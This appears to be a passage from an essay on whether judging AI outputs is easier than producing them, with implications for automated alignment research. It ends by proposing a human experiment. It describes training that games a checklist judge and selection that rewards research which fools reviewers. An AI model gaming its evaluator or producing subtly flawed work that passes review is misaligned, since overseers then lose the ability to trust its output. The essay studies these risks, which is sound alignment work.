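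The researchers then trained the smaller model on comparisons made by a frozen copy of itself. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time, and all three made the same choice on 70.8% of pairs. When they could not call a tie, two annotators agreed about 80% of the time. The model therefore improved by human standards without learning from human judgments or a stronger model.

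The same experiments show how such training can fail. When a judge scored each story against a fixed checklist, the scores rose steadily, but the stories showed no consistent improvement and some contained strings of stray symbols. Training on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, raised overall quality for about 100 steps and then lowered it, even as the stories kept improving on that criterion. Motwani and colleagues avoided this by adding a new criterion every 100 steps, which suggests that the model's judgments were good enough to train on, but only if the criteria kept changing.

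### The case that it is not

Many examples of easy checking come from problems that people chose because the answers are easy to check. For other problems, producing an answer is easier than checking one. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will. Leike also notes that signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and that encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether scrambled data contains one.

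A developer can avoid some of these problems by accepting only programs that obviously stop. That works if the author is cooperative, or if someone else can point out a hidden flaw in a way the developer can check. Contests in writing deceptive code are somewhat encouraging, because readers can often recognise the trick once someone explains it. The approach works less well if nobody finds the flaw, or if recognising it takes expertise the developer lacks. Leike concedes that when code is too risky to run, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding its flaws.

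Training can create this problem even if no one intends to deceive. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier proposal to have AI do alignment research, objects that selecting research that looks promising to a reviewer also selects research that fools the reviewer. Suppose half of a model's mistakes are obvious and half are subtle, and that reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 50% of mistakes overall, and 90% of the mistakes they approve are subtle. If training makes the model's future mistakes resemble the approved ones, reviewers will catch only 18% in the next round and 11% in the one after.

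Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, build a detailed argument on this effect. They distinguish tasks with clear success criteria, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" tasks without them. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a bus in an image without being able to fully specify what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues put writing in the same group. They worry instead about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong.

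Judging whether an advanced AI system is safe involves at least two such tasks. Researchers can't put the system in a dangerous situation to see what it does, so they have to decide how much indirect tests reveal about its behavior. They also have to combine many findings whose errors may be related. Ten papers might each be sound by their own standards and give good reasons to think a system safe. But if all ten depend on the same wrong assumption, together they provide much less evidence than ten independent results, and the overall assessment could still be wrong.

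Other sciences recover from bad judgment by testing ideas repeatedly. Nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through an invisible ether until experiments and a new theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research may not get the same chance, because the first clear sign of a mistake could be the release of a dangerous system.

Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect more hidden errors in AI-written research than in human research, but they don't measure the difference. Agreement between reviewers can't settle the question, because reviewers who confidently approve flawed research, as Bowkis and colleagues fear they will, might still agree with one another very often.

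Davidson and colleagues found a case in which models judged answers less accurately than they produced them. The researchers taught the models an invented fact, then trained them on a changed version of it. Afterward, the models gave the new answer and almost never the old one, but when asked to check each answer, they confirmed both. The new material contained no statement that the old answer was now false. People may make the same mistake when they check work against outdated knowledge, though the experiment didn't test people.

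Leike has since moved somewhat closer to the critics' view on research. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), which discusses work at Anthropic, reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite much effort in 2025. Leike remains optimistic because much alignment research has measurable results, and researchers could compensate for unreliable taste by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting experiments. That plan depends much more on tests that can expose bad ideas than on people's ability to recognise good ideas by reading them.

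The two sides disagree less about ordinary writing than their general statements suggest. Bowkis and colleagues accept that people can supervise it, and the training results support that view. The dispute is mainly about work whose flaws stay hidden from a reader, and neither side has directly measured how well people judge such work compared with how well they produce it.

### An experiment that would measure the gap

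None of these studies gave the same people equal time to write and to judge, then scored both against an independent standard. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors did both, but on different numbers of prompts and with nothing to equalize their effort. In the summarization project, raters improved summaries and other people recognised most of the improvements, but nobody measured how well those raters could judge.

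A direct test needs tasks that have known answers but are hard for the participants. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources. One is work that non-experts find difficult but experts can evaluate, which provides a standard for judging the non-experts. The other is research questions whose results exist but are unknown to the participants, who could, for example, design an experiment or predict which of two methods worked better.

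Each participant would write answers to half of the tasks and choose between two answers to each of the rest, in random order. Nobody should judge a task they have written about, because writing might change what they notice. Experts who don't know which answers participants chose would then score all the answers.

The source of the answers determines what the experiment measures. If participants choose between answers written by other members of their group, the gain from choosing is the human equivalent of the gap that Motwani and colleagues define for models. Some pairs should contain an answer of about the participant's own standard and a clearly better one, to test whether people can recognise work beyond their own ability. Pairs of model-written answers would show whether, in practice, people get better results by choosing than by writing.

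The incorrect or inferior answers have to be plausible. Davidson and colleagues note that "Banana" is much easier to reject than "London" as the capital of France. They also subtract the score a participant could get without any knowledge, for example by accepting every statement.

The experiment need not be large. If experts score both answers in every pair and make no errors, about a dozen independent choices would usually be enough to detect the gain expected at 73% agreement. At 53% agreement, it would take about 120. Scoring errors would raise both numbers, and so would reusing the same few participants or tasks.

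Some participants should also judge a shared set of pairs, then judge a few of them again later. The researchers could then compare the measured gap with the gain predicted from agreement. If participants gain less than predicted, they are probably agreeing partly on something other than quality. If they agree little with each other but their own choices stay consistent, and the task has no right answer, the researchers should measure each person's gain by that person's own preferences.

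A developer also needs to know how much rater time each method takes. If a comparison takes three minutes and a demonstration takes thirty, raters can make ten comparisons in the time it takes to write one demonstration. Researchers could give the same raters a fixed number of hours for each method, train one copy of a model on the comparisons and another on the demonstrations, and score both against the independent standard. They could also train a third copy on demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards, as Ouyang and colleagues did, using data collected in the same number of hours. This would show whether combining the methods in that order works better than using either alone.
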